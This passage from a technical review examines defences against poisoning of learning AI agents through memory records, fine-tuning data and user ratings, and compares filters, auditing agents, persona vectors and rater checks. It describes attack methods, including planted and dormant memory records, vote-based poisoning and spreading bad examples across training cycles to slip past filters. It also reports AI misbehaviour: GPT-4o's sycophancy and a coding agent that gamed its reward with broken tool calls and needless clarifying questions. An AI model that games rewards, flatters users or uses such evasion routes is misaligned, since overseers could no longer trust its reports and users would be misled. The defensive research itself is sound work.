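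Gao and colleagues tested twelve defences on the same planted cases, so the results are easier to compare than figures from separate experiments. Some cases need only one false record. In others, several records look harmless until the agent reads them together. For example, one note might say that a project has two settings servers, another might say that the newer one is faster, and a third might give the newer one's address. In dormant cases, a record affects the agent only in a particular situation, such as when the agent prepares a monthly report.

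For eight of the defences, the table shows the share of answers that matched the attacker's aim, averaged over the ten models and three types of storage. The last column shows how often the agents answered correctly when nothing had been planted.

| Defence | All attacks | One record | Several records | Dormant record | Correct, clean memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.6% | 45.4% | 51.7% | 76.7% | 94.4% |
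| Perplexity filter | 58.6% | 50.5% | 45.2% | 68.8% | 61.3% |
| Perplexity with novelty checks | 30.5% | 20.7% | 28.1% | 37.0% | 93.2% |
| Novelty filter | 43.4% | 41.1% | 20.4% | 54.1% | 94.0% |
| Adapted memory sanitisation | 27.3% | 8.4% | 29.8% | 37.0% | 93.0% |
| Consistency check | 20.1% | 4.8% | 22.5% | 27.8% | 93.7% |
| Small model as judge | 17.8% | 12.1% | 22.4% | 19.2% | 93.8% |
| Source weighting at retrieval | 52.4% | 43.7% | 17.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
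| Consistency, novelty and source weighting | 10.7% | 3.9% | 11.6% | 14.2% | 93.8% |

Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a language model. If the model gives each of the n tokens in a text the probability p_j, based on the tokens before it, the perplexity is

exp(−(1/n) Σ log p_j)

A filter that rejects high-perplexity text catches strings of odd characters but misses many planted memories, which are usually fluent. It can also reject genuine technical notes, because they are full of web addresses, file names and code. As a result, the filter barely reduced the attacks and made the agents much worse at their ordinary tasks. Combining perplexity with checks for how much a record differs from existing memory worked better.

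The consistency check compares a candidate record with trusted records already in memory and calculates

risk = 0.45 · overlap + 0.35 · mismatch + 0.20 · update wording

Overlap is the share of words in common, mismatch covers details such as conflicting addresses, and the last term detects words like "replace". The filter rejects a record if its risk exceeds 0.58. If memory contains nothing on the subject, the overlap is 0 and the risk can't exceed 0.55, so a false note on a new subject always gets in. But a true note that a server has moved could have an overlap of 0.5, a conflicting address and a word like "replace", which would put its risk at about 0.78 and cause the filter to reject it.

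This kind of mistake doesn't show up in the last column of the table. Gao and colleagues' consistency and novelty filters admit the clean background records without checking them, so the agents' accuracy with a clean memory is weak evidence of how many genuine updates these filters would reject. For defences with an adjustable threshold, Gao and colleagues aimed to keep 85% of harmless records in a separate calibration set. In an additional test, where the agents needed a legitimate update to answer correctly, only 2.2% of their answers were correct when a control rejected every record, though this shows only the worst case.

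Attacks that use several records are hard to stop when records are written, because a filter would have to check each new record in combination with those already stored. If memory holds 500 records, a new one can form 500 pairs and 124,750 groups of three with them, too many for any filter to pass to a judge model. The filter also can't predict which situation will trigger a dormant record. After write screening, 47% of the dormant records still influenced an answer.

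### Checking again at retrieval

A filter that runs when the agent retrieves a record has access to the question and the other records the agent will read with it. In Gao and colleagues' main tests, the agent retrieved only three records at once, so a judge could easily have read them together.

The retrieval screen in Torres and colleagues' system judges each record against the current question. It drops records that are irrelevant or contradict trusted information, as well as instructions and unverifiable claims from untrusted sources. When this screen was combined with the strictest write policy, fewer than 12% of attacks changed the agent's behaviour on the three stronger models. On Llama 3.1 8B, 20% did, so the screen made up for much of what the write policy had missed. But since the screen judges each record separately, several harmless-looking ones could still get through and combine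 into an attack.

Source weighting ranks records from less trusted sources lower without rejecting them. In Gao and colleagues' version, the software multiplies a record's relevance by 0.7 if it came from the user, 0.4 if it came from a tool and 0.3 if it came from another agent. This cut the success rate of attacks that used several records from 52% to 17%, probably because one of the records often dropped out of the top three. It hardly helped against attacks that used a single false record.

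Under the same weights, a summary can undo a defence. Summaries have a weight of 0.9, so a planted sentence from a tool more than doubles in weight if a summary includes it. The rule for combining labels would instead give the summary the lowest weight among its sources.

Attackers who plant many records can leave signs in when and how the records arrived. *MemShield*, by Deshmukh and Das, describes a filter that looks for retrieved records with the same writer, a similar time of writing or a similar context. The filter sends borderline groups to a judge model and lets clean ones through. Across 48 combinations of models, search methods and datasets, the filter raised the median detection rate from 30% to 100% while making 68% fewer calls to the judge.

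MemShield also sets a limit on false alarms. The developer runs the judge on N harmless groups of records and chooses a threshold that only a small share α of them exceed. The expected false alarm rate for new harmless groups is then at most

α + 1/(N + 1)

which was about 8.2% in these tests. With α = 5%, for instance, about 30 harmless groups would give this figure. The limit is an average and applies only while new records resemble the ones used for calibration. A lone planted record also leaves no pattern of coordination to find, and a colleague who imports a whole folder of notes at once might look like an attacker.

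Retrieving fewer records can also help. When the hospital agent already had six genuine records, two of them about the patient in question, attacks on GPT-4o-mini succeeded about 6% of the time with three retrieved records and 38% with ten. With an empty memory, the rate was 62%. A plausible explanation is that genuine records on the same subject compete with the planted ones, though Sunil and colleagues used only one pair of patients. But an agent that reads only three records may miss something it needs.

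### Deleting a bad record

Microsoft (2026) points out that attacks through memory are harder to investigate because the harm occurs outside the conversation in which the attacker planted the text. Once somebody has found the planted record, deleting it usually stops the attack. Gao and colleagues deleted the planted records and repeated the questions that the agents had answered as the attacker wanted. In each of the three kinds of attack, more than 90% of the answers became correct.

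Deleting a note doesn't remove its lesson if the agent has already copied that lesson into another record. Suppose the coding agent believed the stranger's guide, used the address in a second project and wrote a note about how it set up that project. Deleting the original note leaves the second one in place, and the second looks like the agent's own experience.

*Revoked but Still Authoritative* (2026) measured this problem with revoked policies. When agents wrote nothing to memory, a filter that removed the revoked policy from what they retrieved prevented the unsafe action in all 810 trials. But when agents that had followed the policy saved their decisions to memory, some later agents still acted unsafely. The filter did not remove the saved decisions because nobody had revoked them.

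*MemTX* (2026) describes a memory that uses lineage records, much like those in Ouyang and Hou's system, to find and repair everything that depended on a wrong belief.

Even a complete repair of the agent's memory can't unsend an email or reverse a payment. MemTX therefore delays irreversible actions while a relevant record is still tentative. In its example, an agent can't issue a refund until the memory system has accepted or discarded the belief that the customer is entitled to one.

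## Screening fine-tuning examples

A fine-tuned model doesn't store each training example as a separate record that can be deleted, so screening out a bad example before training is much easier than retraining without it. However, some harm only becomes visible after training.

### From a logged session to new weights

Examples reach a training run by two main routes. Companies like Cursor take them from their users' sessions. At a cloud service, a customer uploads a file of example conversations and gets a private version of a model tuned on that file. The file may also contain an agent's past work, since OpenAI's guide to one such service, *Supervised fine-tuning*, lists logged data as a suitable source.

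If the developer's upgrade session enters a training set by either route, a filter has four chances to stop it.

| Where a filter can act | What it can examine | What a rejection costs |
|---|---|---|
| On each example, before training | The text, its source and its rating | One example |
| On the whole set, before training | Patterns that run across examples | The set, or the part that raised the alarm |
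| In a trial update | Behaviour with the material and without it | The computing time for the trial |
| On the updated model, before release | Everything the new weights do in a test | The whole training run |

Each row offers better evidence than the one before it but takes more resources to act on. A developer would therefore want to run the least demanding checks on every example and the more demanding ones only on the examples that remain. The ratings also need screening, since they determine which behaviour the training reinforces.

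### What fine-tuning services check

Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* describes the checks its Azure cloud service runs when customers fine-tune models of the GPT-4 generation. Before training starts, Azure scans the customer's data for violence, sexual content, hate and unfairness, and self-harm. If it finds content above a set severity, the job fails and the customer gets a message naming the categories. Customers cannot change the thresholds.

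Fixed thresholds can block unpleasant data that people need for a good purpose. Ayala (2025), in *RAI checks when training a fine-tuned model in Azure AI*, a question on Microsoft's support forum, describes a job that failed because the scan reported 70 cases of violence. Her organisation needed those examples to train a classifier. It already had permission to adjust the content filters on its deployed models, but this did not cover training data. A company fine-tuning on logs from agents that do security work would have the same problem.

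OpenAI's guide concentrates on testing the finished model, but users' reports show that the company also screens files. In *Public Moderation API Passed, But Fine-Tuning File Still Rejected*, a customer describes running every row of a file through OpenAI's public moderation tool, which approved almost all of them. The fine-tuning platform still rejected the file as unsafe. The platform may apply a stricter threshold to each row or add up the risk across the file, but one customer's experience isn't enough to tell which.

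OpenAI is winding the platform down. New customers can no longer use it, and existing ones can start training jobs only for the coming months. Companies that train on their own users' logs need similar checks, but they write and apply the rules themselves while also wanting the data to pass.

These scans look for offensive or dangerous content. A false settings address fits none of Microsoft's four categories, so the stranger's claim would pass at any threshold. Better categories would help only partly, because checks on single examples cannot be sufficient. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025) points out that research has shown this.

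### An agent that audits the whole job

Egler and her co-authors had another AI agent do the inspection. Their auditor, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4, could examine the training data, the original model and the tuned model, and it chose what to look at next. It ended by giving a risk score from 0 to 10.

The auditor could read individual examples or ask other models to summarise the whole file in pieces. The summaries mattered when only 1% of the examples in a file were bad. An audit usually lasted about 20 steps, and an auditor that read one random example at each step would have only an 18% chance of seeing a bad one (1 − 0.99²⁰).

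The auditor could also ask both models the same question and compare their answers, write small programs, and run a standard benchmark of 330 harmful requests. The benchmark often found little, because some of the tuned models misbehaved only under particular conditions. The auditor could work out a likely condition from the training data and adapt the benchmark to it, which required access to both the data and the model.

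Egler and colleagues tested the auditor on eight models tuned for harmful purposes and five tuned for harmless ones, and ran 20 audits on each. Basic content moderation had detected none of the eight harmful datasets.

| What the auditor could use | Detection with no false alarms | Detection at 1% false alarms | Detection at 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard benchmark | 0.6% | 19.4% | 29.4% |
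| Training data | 18.1% | 23.1% | 43.1% |
| Data and both models | 5.6% | 20.3% | 40.4% |
| Data, both models, adapted benchmark | 45.3% | 47.7% | 57.6% |
| Data, both models, adapted benchmark, summaries | 0% | 4.2% | 59.5% |
| The same, plus writing programs | 6.2% | 56.2% | 60.1% |
| Ten audits with data and both models, reviewed by another auditor | 49.4% | 50.7% | 55.8% |

The main result, a 56.2% detection rate at a 1% false alarm rate, depends on very few cases. Each configuration included 100 audits of harmless models, so 1% is a single audit, and a developer who could not accept that one false alarm would catch only 6.2% of the attacks. Having another auditor review ten audits looks more dependable, because its detection rate hardly changes between the columns.

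Giving the auditor more tools did not always help, because an auditor that can test a model in many ways can eventually get bad behaviour out of a harmless one. Some of the false alarms did reflect real problems. For example, the model tuned on a language with little available text sometimes failed to refuse harmful requests, although nobody had intended that. For a filter on a learning agent, this is arguably a correct detection, because the agent's owner wants to know if an update weakened its refusals, whether or not an attacker caused it.

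Sonnet 4 dates from 2025, and a current model would probably do better. Attackers can write training examples aimed at the auditor, for instance by trying to convince it that the file is harmless. Egler and colleagues tried to distract their auditor and failed, but they think a skilled attacker might succeed.

### Forecasts before training

The auditor needs a tuned model to question, so the developer has to pay for the training run before learning whether it was a mistake. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, tried to predict the result from the data. Their test has more than 5,000 questions, each about how likely it is that training a particular model on a particular dataset will make a failure such as deception or sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) clearly more common. To get the answers, they fine-tuned 17 models using 32 datasets.

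Leading AI models did poorly at this when Chen and colleagues asked them directly, with AUROCs from 0.48 to 0.65, where 0.5 is guessing. A more elaborate forecaster reached 0.80. It uses GPT-5 to search a dataset of 1,000 rows, read 100 to 200 of them and report what could corrupt a model. Another step scores how strongly the data push towards the failure in question and, separately, towards misbehaviour of any kind. A simple statistical formula then combines these scores with how often the failure usually occurs and how prone the model already is to it.

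The formula relied mostly on the score for misbehaviour of any kind, so the forecaster is better seen as a way to detect data that corrupt a model generally than as a way to predict which fault will appear. *From Data to Behavior* (2026) also makes predictions only for whole datasets, and leaves finding individual bad examples to future research.

When a forecast predicts a fault, the developer still has to decide which rows to remove. Chen and colleagues gave the forecast and the reasons for it to a classifier, which checked the rows one at a time and dropped those that showed the predicted fault. They repeated this until no forecast risk was higher than for harmless data. The classifier found more of the bad rows with the forecast than without it, because the forecast identified the fault to look for.

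They then applied the method to 1,000 rows of UltraChat, a public collection of conversations. All the rows had already passed OpenAI's fine-tuning filter. On a multiple-choice test, training on the rows the method kept added the least misbehaviour, or tied for the least, in all four models, but deleting the same number of rows at random sometimes did as well. In longer conversations with an automated auditing tool, GPT-4.1's score for concerning behaviour rose by 0.09 after training on the kept rows and by 0.13 after training on all the rows. The error bars overlapped, so this is weak evidence that the method improved how the model behaves in use.

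### Batches and streams

Both the auditor and the forecaster begin with a complete set of examples, or batch. A filter can search a batch, count things in it and compare any two examples before it decides about either. In a stream, the examples arrive one at a time, and the agent learns from each before the next arrives. The two filters have different inputs:

Batch: F(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) → a decision on every example

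Stream: F(xₜ, H) → a decision on xₜ only

Here H is whatever the filter has kept from earlier examples. A filter that has kept nothing checks each example separately, even if a sophisticated model runs it.

Suppose 300 of 10,000 sessions contain the same unfamiliar settings address. A filter that screens the sessions as a batch can detect the repetition with a simple count. A filter that screens them one at a time, with no memory of earlier sessions, would treat the address as new all 300 times. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* warns that an attacker could exploit this by giving an agent harmful examples one by one instead of uploading them to a fine-tuning service as a file.

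Some developers remove hazardous material from a model's original training data so that the model never learns it. According to the same post, this filtering would protect less than it does now if agents kept learning after release, because they could pick the material up again a piece at a time.

One remedy is for the filter to keep a count of every web address, package name and instruction that the agent has learned from, along with the sources of each. This takes little storage, but it detects repetition only in the things the designer chose to count. Keeping every example instead would allow any later search, but it would require storing users' sessions for as long as the agent learns, which a company that has promised to delete them could not do.

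The other remedy is to collect updates into batches, as Cursor already does in its five-hour cycle. A developer's correction is nearly as useful if it reaches the model in the evening instead of at noon. But the filter still needs a memory of earlier batches, because an attacker who needs 250 examples can put five into each of 50 cycles, which takes about ten days at Cursor's pace. A defender can't count on clean training in between to weaken the attack, although it did weaken one of the backdoors that Souly and colleagues studied.

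A batch filter could therefore examine each new set together with a sample of the examples it admitted over the past month. The attacker would have to add examples even more slowly, or spread them so thinly that the sample contains too few to notice. How far back the filter should look depends on how long an example keeps affecting the model's behavior, which developers would have to measure for their own models.

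### Training with and without an example

An effect test measures what an example does to the learner, however innocent the text looks. An early version comes from spam filters, which learn from the mail people receive, so spammers can influence their training. *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, 2008) showed that an attacker who supplied 1% of the training messages could make a popular filter misclassify 36% of legitimate mail.

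Their defence, "reject on negative impact", tests each new message Q before the filter learns from it. The software draws 20 messages from the existing mail as a small training set T and another 50 as a validation set V. It trains one filter on T and another on T plus Q, then compares how well they classify V. It does this five times and takes the average. Nelson and colleagues describe the calculation in words, but for legitimate mail it amounts to

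impact(Q) = (1/5) Σ [c(Tᵢ ∪ {Q}, Vᵢ) − c(Tᵢ, Vᵢ)]

where c(T, V) is the number of legitimate messages in V that a filter trained on T classifies correctly. The software rejects Q if the impact is far enough below zero.

In a preliminary experiment, every attack message lowered the number of correct classifications by at least 6.8 on average. None of 120 ordinary spam messages lowered it by more than 4.4. Any limit between those values would have caught every attack with no false alarms.

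The separation was so clean partly because the training sets were so small. One planted message among 21 has a large effect, while one session among 100,000 has almost none. For a language model, the natural measure is the loss, a number that shows how badly the model predicts the validation examples:

Δ(x) = loss after training with x − loss after training without x

For a single session, Δ(x) would usually be smaller than the variation between two training runs on identical data. Testing each session would also require at least one extra training run.

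Many small harms can pass such a test even if the measurement is perfect. Suppose the filter rejects any example that raises the error rate by more than 0.5 percentage points, and an attacker plants 1,000 examples that each raise it by 0.01 points. The filter accepts them all, and if their effects add up, the error rate rises by 10 points. The filter misses this because it compares each example with the same clean starting point and never measures their combined effect.

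Testing a whole batch at once measures the combined effect and needs far fewer training runs. If a batch of 1,024 examples fails, the developer can split it in half, test both halves and keep dividing the one that fails, which isolates a single bad example after ten rounds. But if the harm comes from 200 examples that each contribute a little, the harm in each half may fall below the test's limit as soon as the batch is split. Useful examples can also hide harm. An update that makes an agent much better at upgrading libraries but slightly more likely to skip its checks may raise its average score, so the test needs a separate score for each behaviour that matters.

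Nelson and colleagues also found an attack that their defence could not distinguish from ordinary mail. The attack aimed to block one particular message that the victim had not yet received. The existing mail contained nothing like that message, so the validation set showed no damage. A false settings address would pass an effect test for the same reason, unless one of the validation questions was about that library.

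### Persona vectors

Retraining a large model for each example is out of the question, but a developer can estimate the effect from the model's activations. Anthropic published a method for this in 2025. It relies on the finding that a trait such as sycophancy corresponds roughly to a direction in those long lists of numbers, which the company calls a persona vector. To find the direction, a developer collects responses that show the trait and responses that do not. The persona vector is the difference between the average activations of the two groups, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains:

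v = mean activation with the trait − mean activation without the trait

Each training example consists of a prompt x and a response y. The developer lets the current model write its own response y′ to the same prompt and calculates the projection difference, which Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, write in this form:

score(x, y) = v · [a(x, y) − a(x, y′)]

Here a(x, y) is the model's activation for prompt x and response y. The dot product measures how far the difference points along v. A high score means the training response shows more of the trait than the model's own response, so training on it would push the model towards the trait.

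Suppose a user asks for an opinion on a bad plan, and the logged answer praises it. The example's sycophancy score is high if the model would have criticised the plan, but near zero if the model would have praised it just as warmly, because then there is little left to learn from the example. A text judge that reads only the logged answer can't tell these cases apart.

According to The Decoder, Anthropic tried the method on collections of real conversations such as LMSYS-Chat-1M. The method identified examples that promote malice, sycophancy or made-up facts, including some that did not look problematic to people and that an LLM judge could not flag. This result is the best reason to use activations in addition to text, because it shows that the two methods catch different examples. It does not show that activations catch more overall.

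Kowal and colleagues tested such scores by mixing harmless examples with an equal number of bad ones, removing the highest-scoring examples and training a model on the rest. The projection difference worked well when the bad examples were close in subject to the trait, as with malicious opinions, but became unreliable when they were further away, as with mathematics answers that contained mistakes. Data attribution methods, which use the training process to estimate which examples cause a behaviour, were more reliable in those cases but slower. They took over 1,100 seconds to score 1,000 examples, compared with 142 seconds for the projection difference.

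A still simpler version, which took 57 seconds to run, leaves out y′ and scores only v · a(x, y). On OpenAssistant, a collection of conversations written by volunteers, training on all the English data raised a model's malice score from 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100. Training on the 5% of examples that this version rated safest raised it only to 0.8, and the model became as good at following instructions as it did with all the data. Keeping so little data may work when the goal is a general skill like following instructions. But an agent meant to learn which files a script generates would lose most of those lessons with the other 95%.

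Persona vectors detect only the traits that somebody has thought to measure. They can't detect a false belief, such as a wrong settings address, because it isn't a trait and has no direction of its own. The usual method, which compares responses that show a trait with responses that don't, can also fail when a model is well behaved. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) reports that the open-weight model gpt-oss-20b refused to write any evil responses, which left one of the two groups empty. The researchers had to take the direction from a fine-tuned variant and test whether it transferred to the original.

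When examples arrive in a stream, the method has an advantage over Reject on Negative Impact, because a filter can add up the scores. Ten thousand examples that each push the agent slightly towards flattery would produce a large total, even if none of them stood out. The filter would store only one number per trait, and it could stop the agent's learning when that number passed a limit. Kowal and colleagues did not test a running total. The developer would also have to remeasure the directions as the weights change, as with probes.

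### Tests of the updated model

The last chance to block harmful learning is after training, before anyone uses the new weights. OpenAI tests each customer's tuned model in 13 categories, including illegal acts, self-harm and threats. If too many answers in one category fail, the company blocks the model and tells the customer which category failed. Microsoft holds simulated conversations with the tuned model and blocks it if harmful answers are too frequent.

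*Fine-tuning job fails after 3 retries during moderation eval refusals_v3*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, includes a log of one such job. The platform checked the files in seven seconds, trained for about 47 minutes and then began to test the model against its policies. The test failed with an internal error, and after the third attempt the platform marked the whole job as failed. Withholding an untested model is the safe choice, but a company that wants a new version every five hours would often be tempted to skip the test.

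The tests can change. The customer in *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals* retrained with the same dataset and settings that had passed before, but this time the model failed. Someone replied on the forum that OpenAI had released an update to prevent such failures. Anyone comparing versions of an agent over months should therefore run the same test on all of them, alongside any newer tests.

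A test before release covers only the behaviour its questions bring out. In Egler and colleagues' experiments, an auditor with only the standard benchmark caught fewer than a fifth of the attacks at a 1% false alarm rate. A test works better when its questions are written from the training data. If many sessions in a batch mention a new settings address for a library, a program could ask both the old and the new model where the library gets its settings, and hold the update if the answers differ. A person would still have to find out which answer is right.

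Screening can also miss harm that builds up over repeated updates. Egler and colleagues assume that the original model is harmless and look only for what fine-tuning added. But if an agent retrains several times a day, its "original" model is the product of earlier updates. If the tests allow each version to be half a percentage point worse than the one before, and the company releases four versions a day, the agent could be 20 points worse after ten days without failing any test. Comparing every version with one fixed model that people have examined thoroughly prevents this, although the comparison gets harder to interpret as the agent learns legitimate new behavior.

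When a model fails, the developer knows that the batch contained something bad but not what it was. Data attribution can help find it. Goodfire's *Probe based data attribution* reports that removing the examples a probe ranked highest reduced harmful answers more than removing those chosen by an LLM judge. Without such a method, the developer has to throw away the whole cycle's good lessons along with the bad.

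The developer could also try to repair the model. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* suggests a small amount of character training before each daily release to reinforce the values and manner the developer wants. Chen and colleagues see a danger in relying on repairs, because safety training after every failed test can fit the model to those tests and may teach it to hide a fault it still has.

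Some providers keep checking models after release. AWS's *Abuse detection* explains that Amazon's cloud service may run classifiers on users' inputs to tuned models and on the models' outputs. These checks can reveal faults that appear only in real use. But if the agent learns from its sessions, the faulty outputs may already be in the next training set by the time anyone notices them. The developer then has to remove them from that set as well as withdraw the model.

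## Screening ratings and rewards gathered in use

A training example can be accurate and come from an honest user, yet still teach an agent the wrong thing because of the score attached to it. When an agent learns from its own use through reinforcement learning, each example consists of a request x, the agent's response y and a reward r, which software works out from what the user did next. In a simple version of the method, the change to the weights is

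Δθ = η · (r − b) · ∇ log p(y | x)

Here p(y | x) is the probability that the model gives this response, ∇ marks the direction in which changing the weights raises that probability fastest, η is the step size and b is the average reward. The same text becomes more likely if its reward is above average and less likely if its reward is below average.

Suppose the agent reports that it changed the template because a script generates the file, and the developer gives this a thumbs-down because the upgrade took all afternoon. A content classifier doesn't flag the text, and a provenance check confirms that the developer is a trusted user. Training on the rating still makes the agent less likely to change the template next time. Conversely, if the agent uses the stranger's settings address, the tests pass, and the developer accepts the code, training rewards the agent for using that address.

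### From a click to a reward

| Signal | Usual reward | Why it may mislead | A possible independent check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thumbs up or down | Positive or negative for the whole response | People may reward flattery, or vote on something other than the answer | A rating from someone outside the conversation |
| Accepted edit | Positive if the user accepts it, negative if not | People accept code that they have not read closely | Whether the code is still there weeks later |
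| Correction | Negative for the step that the user corrected | The user may be mistaken | The project's files or documentation |
| Task outcome | Positive if the tests pass or the order goes through | The agent may satisfy the test without doing the job | A test that the agent could not read or change |

Converting user behavior into rewards involves some arbitrary choices. *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment*, a page in the documentation for the reinforcement learning framework RLinf, describes a code completion plugin that counts a suggestion as accepted when the user presses Tab. If the user makes other edits or does not press Tab within ten seconds, the plugin reports a rejection. It therefore reports a rejection when a developer looks away for that long to answer a question, even though the suggestion may have been good.

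Cursor built a much larger system of this kind for its own completion model, Tab. In 2025 the model handled over 400 million requests a day, and it took Cursor 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new version and collect the data for the next training step. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the idea with a simplified reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the user would accept a suggestion with probability p, the expected reward for showing it is

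0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore does best by making no suggestion whenever p is below 25%. The real reward also depends on a suggestion's size and other factors. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate.

Users can accept bad code. Cursor also tracks a "Keep Rate", the fraction of an agent's changes that remain in the user's codebase after fixed intervals. When it tested a version of Composer that had learned from live use, edits persisted 2.28% more often and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.

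A filter could quarantine accepted edits until it is clear whether the user kept them, but the delay would make them out of date for training. Jackson and colleagues want each batch to come from the version of Composer that they are about to update, because older data make it easier to push a behaviour past the point where it helps. With a new version every five hours, an edit held for a week would be more than 30 versions old.

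### One user's votes

*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) tested whether one ordinary user could change a model for everyone just by asking questions and rating the answers. The user cannot write the model's responses or edit the training data. But the model's answers vary, so the user can ask a question in a way that sometimes produces a false statement, then upvote the false answers and downvote the true ones. If the company trains on these votes, it reinforces the false statement.

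The researchers simulated this by training Zephyr-7B, a small open model, on 2,000 rated examples. 10% came from the attacker and the rest from a public collection of ordinary feedback. One aim was to make the model treat an invented animal as real. The model chose the false description in 5% of multiple-choice questions before the training and 51% afterwards, or 65% when the attacker's requests had included the question that the false statement was meant to answer. Scores on a general knowledge test hardly moved, so a routine test before release would probably have missed the change.

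As in Souly and colleagues' poisoning experiments, the number of bad examples mattered more than their share. For false financial news, the model favoured the planted claim 34% of the time with no attack and 73% of the time with only 100 planted ratings among 10,000 ordinary ones. Hillel and colleagues suggest that the planted ratings all push the weights the same way, while ordinary feedback about other subjects does little to oppose them. A company can't count on millions of honest users to offset an attacker's ratings if none of them rates answers on the same subject.

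The effect was much weaker when the model had to answer in its own words. With up to 5,000 examples, of which as many as 40% were planted, it reverted to its earlier answers about the animal and the financial news. A preliminary run with 5,000 planted examples out of 10,000 produced false answers 16% of the time. Insecure code was easier to teach. After the standard attack with 200 planted examples, the model wrote it in 60% of open-ended solutions. A plausible reason is that the model could already write the code both safely and unsafely, so the votes only had to shift it toward the unsafe version.

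Most of these results come from KTO, a training method that learns from separate thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. With DPO, which learns from pairs of better and worse answers, the reported figures were only 11% for multiple choice and 5% for open questions, although Hillel and colleagues call the effects comparable. They also could not test the safeguards that commercial services may have. The experiments show that votes can insert facts into a model as well as change its style, but they are poor evidence of how many votes an attack on a large commercial model would take.

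### Checking the rater

The model itself writes the false text in this attack, so a record of who wrote each response would show only a trusted author. The filter also needs to know where the request and the rating came from. It can record which account voted, how old the account is, how many votes it has cast and on what subjects. If each identity is limited to five ratings, planting 100 would require 20 accounts. Most people's votes are spread over whatever they are working on, so 100 votes about one obscure claim are odd even if they arrive slowly. An honest specialist might produce the same pattern, which is a reason to quarantine such votes instead of deleting them.

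Agreement between raters is harder to use than it sounds. In most logs only one person has rated any given answer, so the developer has to show a sample of answers to other people. Raw agreement can also look high by chance. The usual correction is Cohen's kappa,

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If 90% of all votes are thumbs-up, two people who vote at random in that proportion agree 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²). Observed agreement of 85% then gives a κ of only 0.17, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

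Users' standards also shift over time. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) analyses votes from a site where people compare the answers of two anonymous models. For pairs of models that had not changed, the share of English-language votes for "both are bad" rose by about 1.5 percentage points a month, and the Chinese-language share rose by about 2.4. At the English rate, a filter set to raise an alarm when bad ratings rise by five points would go off within four months, even if the agent had not changed. The developer can avoid this false alarm by having users also rate an unchanged model and comparing the two models' ratings from the same week.

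### When users agree on the wrong thing

Identity checks and agreement between raters will not help if many honest people reward the same bad habit. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later.

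OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. The update also included other changes, such as to memory and data freshness, and each had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the votes probably amplified the shift because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers.

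No vote has to be dishonest for this to happen. Suppose the total reward gives weight w to the votes and 1 − w to the primary signal, and a flattering answer scores a points higher on votes but c points lower on the primary signal. Training favours flattery as soon as

w · a > (1 − w) · c

With a = 0.2 and c = 0.1, that happens once w exceeds one third. A filter that checks votes one at a time can't detect this, because the problem is the weight the developer gave to all of them.

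OpenAI's checks before release did not catch it either. Its automated tests generally looked good, but none of those used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new model, but the trial relied on votes, preferences and usage patterns, so it was a poor check on a reward that also came from votes. Expert testers provided more independent evidence, and some said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released the model anyway because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision. It has since said that it will treat behaviour problems as reasons to block a release even when the numbers look good. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it also promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

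*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a chat model that learned from users' "Love" reactions and began to overuse phrases like "bye, sending love!", which had often earned that reaction. The share of responses containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.0% when the reactions had a moderate weight in training and to 2.8% when the weight was high. Only the high-weight model began to repeat the word within a response. A friendly goodbye would pass any check on a single example, so the developer has to count such phrases across versions of the model. In this case, trying several weights and choosing a lower one effectively limited the problem.

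### Discarding an example changes the incentive

Composer began making invalid tool calls when Cursor discarded the examples containing them, for the same reason that Tab learned to stay silent. Suppose success earns 1, failure earns −1, and the agent succeeds at a certain kind of task 30% of the time. Attempting the task earns −0.4 on average. A discarded example has no effect on the weights, much like an example with an average reward, so if the average is 0, the agent does better by making a broken call than by attempting the task. Cursor wanted Tab to stay silent when it was likely to be wrong, but it accidentally gave Composer a similar way to avoid the penalty for failure.

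Composer also learned a second way to avoid penalties, which did not depend on a filter. Part of its reward came from the edits it made, and it couldn't be penalised for code it hadn't written, so it learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions. Some such questions are useful, but nothing in the reward limited them, and the share of interactions with edits fell steeply. Jackson and colleagues noticed this in their monitoring and changed the reward.

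A filter on training data therefore creates an incentive whenever the agent's behaviour affects what the filter rejects. If a provenance filter dropped every session that contained web pages, an agent heading for a bad score could escape it by opening a web page. If a filter dropped answers on which raters disagreed, the agent could gain by answering ambiguously. The agent need not plan this, because training makes whatever avoids a penalty relatively more common. It is safer to discard examples for reasons the agent can't influence, such as the age of the rater's account. It is also safer to keep the agent's bad behaviour in the training data with a bad score, as Cursor now does with invalid calls.

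Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to hide in live training than in simulation, because real users want their work done and will complain. The argument is convincing for broken tool calls, which annoy people, but less so for flattery, which GPT-4o's users appeared to enjoy.

### Feedback kept as text

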